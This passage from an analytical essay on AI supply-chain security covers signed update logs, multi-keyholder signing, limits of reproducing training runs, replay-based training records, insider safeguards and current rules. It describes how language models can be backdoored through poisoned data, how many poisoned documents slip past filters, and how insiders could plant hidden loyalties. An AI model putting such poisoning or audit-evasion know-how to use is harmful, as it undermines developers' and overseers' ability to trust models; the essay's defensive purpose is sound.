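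A thief with a stolen key can still sign malware, but has to record the signature in a log that the key's owner can see. That would have helped the companies in Kim and colleagues' survey that did not know their certificates had been abused. A log also exposes a version made for a single vehicle, because a different file has a different hash and needs its own entry. It would not expose an update like the ASUS one, which carried its target list inside a file that every customer received.

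Sigstore, a free signing service, runs a public log for open-source software, and npm's attestations depend on it. The TanStack attacker also signed through Sigstore, so an entry in the log does not show that the signer meant well, and the log is useful only if somebody reads it. An army would not want to publish its updates. It could keep a closed log with copies at an outside inspectorate, but fewer people would then be checking for entries that should not be there.

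### Five keyholders and one build server

The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for update systems, divides signing authority among four roles. The root role specifies which keys are trusted for each role. The targets role signs lists of the files that machines may install, with their hashes. The snapshot role signs a record of which versions of these lists belong together, and the timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is current.

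An intruder who controls the navigation company's update server but has no keys can only withhold updates, and the vehicles will detect this when the current timestamp statement expires. An intruder who also has the timestamp key could hide new versions for longer but could not make the vehicles accept a new file. The vehicles also reject version numbers lower than those they have already received, so an intruder cannot send them an old version with a known flaw.

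The company can require several signatures for any role and keep the most important keys offline. Several current root keyholders must then sign any new list of root keys, so a thief with one stolen key cannot install a key of their own and lock the owner out.

Suppose that each of five keyholders has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, and that the vehicles require three signatures. The chance that a thief gets at least three keys is

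10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.9%.

The factors 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four keyholders out of five. A single keyholder would carry a 10% risk. But if the people who must sign are ill, asleep or out of contact, the company cannot send out an urgent fix. The table assumes that each keyholder also has a 10% chance of being unavailable.

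| Signatures required out of five | Chance that a thief has enough keys | Chance that the owner cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Three is a reasonable compromise here. An army that feared a coup more than a delay might choose four.

These figures are only about the keys. If all five keyholders sign whatever one build server produces, an intruder on that server defeats them all without stealing anything. If the server has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that the vehicles accept a malicious update is

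0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0086 ≈ 10.8%.

With the same server and a single key, the risk would be 19%. Additional signatures reduce it, but cannot bring it below the server's 10%. To get below that, the keyholders would have to build the program separately, from source they had reviewed, and sign only if their hashes matched, which requires a reproducible build. Their risks must also be independent. In the October attack on LiteLLM, one intruder supplied both required approvals.

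Some update systems use TUF, but many do not. Sigstore uses it to distribute its own keys, and the car industry has a variant called Uptane. It is not publicly known whether any of the drones described earlier use something similar.

### Why a second training run proves little

The five keyholders can sign an AI model's file the same way they sign a program, which protects the model from being swapped for another. Forethought recommends hashing the weights immediately after training and keeping the hash in several safe places, so that an intruder would have to alter every copy. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to check regularly that the model they are running still matches the approved hash, ideally through a channel built into the hardware.

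However, developers often compress a model before they install it, which produces a new file with a new hash. Somebody must then confirm that the compressed file comes from the approved one. To check the training itself, the keyholders would have to repeat it and compare the weights.

Repeating a training run would usually produce different weights, because the order in which processors finish their work changes the rounding errors. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸. In a common number format this comes to zero, because the computer rounds away the small number when adding it to the large one. Subtracting the large numbers first gives the correct answer, 10⁻⁶.

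In short tests for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two runs with the same starting model and random seed had the same training error for two steps, then diverged at the third. The finished models can differ in ways that users would notice. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites work in which a retrained model gave different answers on individual examples that the model had got right before retraining.

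Suppose an intruder on the training cluster poisons a run, and the resulting checkpoint has a valid attestation. An auditor who repeats the training on clean machines gets a different hash. The hashes would also have differed if nobody had tampered with the first run, so the mismatch is not evidence of poisoning. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto only move the trust from the model to whoever attests to it, and leave this gap open.

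They call training "inherently non-reproducible", which is too strong, because developers can force processors to add numbers in a fixed order. Hatta describes full reproducibility as difficult but possible, and cites researchers who exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, write that companies increasingly train this way as standard practice, mainly because it makes faults easier to find. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model repeatable.

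In one widely used program, the fixed order of calculations needed for repeatability reduces the throughput of a central part of training by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues found a better schedule that makes this part up to 1.28 times as fast. If both figures applied to the same case, this part would still be about a fifth slower than without the fixed order.

Even then, an auditor would need the same data, software and type of hardware, and enough money to pay for the whole run again. Few organisations could afford that for a leading model, though an army might for a drone's small recognition model. An exact repeat would reproduce any poison in the data, so, like a reproducible build, it can expose an intruder on the training computers but not one who tampered with the inputs.

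### Checking parts of a training run

For developers who cannot repeat a run exactly, Cesarano and Monperrus suggest three partial remedies. The most practical is to divide the pipeline and verify the steps that do repeat exactly. Filtering a dataset, converting a file and compressing finished weights normally give the same result each time, so a second party can redo these steps and compare hashes. An intruder can then tamper undetected only during the training itself. Redoing the compression would also show whether a compressed model comes from the approved checkpoint.

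A statistical check can verify the training step, but less precisely. A verifier repeats the run several times, measures how much honest results vary, and checks whether the suspect model falls within that range. Each repeat takes as much computation as the original run, and a model with a backdoor that does not change its ordinary behaviour may well fall within the range. *SciCheck* (2026) combines a judge model with a commitment to a checkpoint after each pass through the data, which makes it harder for a trainer to fabricate a different training history later.

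The third remedy is hardware attestation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to alter, then use a secret key in the chip to sign a statement of which program ran. This would make it harder to change the training code secretly, but it also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. *OVIG* (2026) calls hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary" because researchers have found ways to attack AI work inside these protected areas. Cesarano and Monperrus wrote that neither statistical checks nor hardware attestation yet existed at the scale of the largest training runs.

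A system from September 2026, described in Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses*, comes closer to practical use. The trainer's computers make a signed record of every update to the weights. Each record contains hashes of the data and a short fingerprint of the weights, made by multiplying the weights by fixed random directions and hashing the result. Storing the weights themselves would be impractical, because a model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, and 100,000 updates would fill 200,000 terabytes. The system then replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, and checks that the declared data and code lead from one recorded state to the next. Since each replay covers a single update, rounding errors have little chance to build up.

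If an intruder slips undeclared data into *k* updates, and the system replays each update with a probability of 1%, the chance that it replays at least one of the altered updates is

1 − 0.99^*k*.

In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work. If an intruder spread that many over 250 updates, the chance of detection would be about 92%. Putting them all into ten updates would reduce it to 10%, although the model might not learn the same thing from such concentrated poisoning. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly, and the detection rates closely matched their theory.

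The tests used models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the largest test, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Leading models are hundreds of times larger. The fast version also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or modify the small, deliberately obscured program that signs the record. That may be reasonable for an academic competition, the intended use, but a state or a company's own leadership could put far more effort into breaking the program.

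The record also certifies only that the developer used the declared data. If that data included poisoned documents, the record will accurately list them. An investigator who later finds a poisoned document can then use the record to check whether a particular model trained on it.

Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust the trainer's machines. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier, without revealing the data, that a computation was done correctly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving a training run is substantially harder than proving a single answer from a finished model, because training is long and partly random, and each step depends on the one before. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, one update of a trillion-parameter model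 would take about a day.

Fine-tuning is a more promising place to start. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that some methods change only a small add-on and leave the large base model fixed, so there is much less to prove. A navy whose contractor adapts an existing model to new mines might be able to demand such a proof, but it would not cover the base model, which somebody else trained.

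### Dividing authority inside the developer

All of these checks depend on the people in charge wanting them to work. An executive who can replace the auditor, delete the record or order staff to sign can defeat them without any technical skill. Forethought therefore argues that security at AI companies must hold even against the most senior insiders. It recommends giving different teams control of different stages of development and having several people review all the code. It also wants human teams to keep these separate roles even when AI could do all the work.

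Banerjee and Aarne would require several people to approve each change to a training dataset and each release of a model, and somebody independent to confirm that the released model is the approved one. They also suggest dividing the work on data filters, so that no insider knows how to get past all of them. They admit that this lowers productivity, may make the filters worse and gives a lot of power to the few people who still understand the whole system.

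A shared approval can also become a formality. An engineer who has to approve 30 changes a day may sign off without checking them. LiteLLM relaxed its own rule in the week of the October attack to publish fixes faster. Commanders would feel the same pressure at the Navy's pace of a new model every six days.

Logs help only if a suspect cannot rewrite them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that accepts new entries but physically prevents anyone from changing old ones, and records of who approved a release and which tests were run beforehand. Keeping copies outside the company would protect the logs from an executive who controls the building. But those copies may contain trade or military secrets, which gives thieves another target. Even an honestly kept log can also omit what people agreed in conversation.

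Forethought proposes giving independent auditors the training data, the code with its full history of changes, and the logs, in addition to the finished model, because planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques that leave traces in the data, code or logs. If a company refuses outsiders this access, Forethought's second choice is an internal team with full access alongside external auditors with less. The internal team would have a conflict of interest, because it may have to accuse the people it works for.

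Auditors cannot read trillions of words, so they depend on filters. Banerjee and Aarne show that if 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor and a filter removes 99.9% of them, the attacker needs to insert 250,000. That is only about 0.0003% of the text in a dataset of 100 trillion tokens. Stricter filters tend to remove a lot of good data too, which makes the model worse. Developers can test whether somebody has weakened a filter by inserting known malicious samples and checking whether it catches them.

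Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards before trying to seize power. It argues that a leader could not remove some of them alone, such as government oversight, and that others would be harder to remove if they worked efficiently and people were convinced they were needed. This seems right for a company with alert employees and a board that asks questions, but it is less convincing for a secret military project, where few people would know that a safeguard had existed.

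### Other suppliers and older versions

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI systems from several providers, and that no single person direct enough of those systems to stage a coup. Using several providers means securing more companies, keys and update servers. Each additional system also needs its own tests, trained operators and spare parts. A small country may not be able to afford that, or may find only one supplier that meets its needs.

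An owner who discovers a compromised version needs an earlier one to return to. For ordinary software, this usually means reinstalling a file. But an AI system also includes instructions to the model, filters on its answers and perhaps a small add-on that works properly only with one exact base model. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that there is normally no record of which versions of these parts were tested together. They propose listing them all in a single file, as package managers already do for ordinary programs. Such a file cannot help a customer whose model runs on the supplier's servers, unless the contract requires the supplier to keep old versions available.

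A TUF client also refuses older versions in case an intruder is sending them, so to return to an older model the owner has to sign the old file again under a new version number. This takes working keys and enough keyholders, when some of them may be under suspicion. An army should therefore practise this in advance. The older model will also bring back any flaws that later versions had fixed, and it may not recognise the enemy's newest weapons.

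### What current rules require

Few rules yet require these measures for AI models. In 2026 Banerjee and Aarne found no framework that set security levels or gave concrete guidance for protecting the integrity of advanced models. They recommended that NIST write one and that companies follow it voluntarily.

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 orders the Pentagon to draw up a security framework for its AI suppliers that covers, among other risks, poisoned data and tampering. The act lets the Pentagon choose the measures. The American government has become less strict about ordinary software. Since 2022 federal agencies had been required to get suppliers to sign a statement that they followed secure development practices, but in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew this requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for.

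The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further on paper, obliging makers of high-risk AI systems to document where their training data came from and, where appropriate, to take measures against poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained models. It does not require signed weights, replayed training steps or several keyholders. It also exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The maker of a facial-recognition drone for the German police would therefore have to document its training data, while the maker of one built only for the Bundeswehr would have to do so only if its contract required it.
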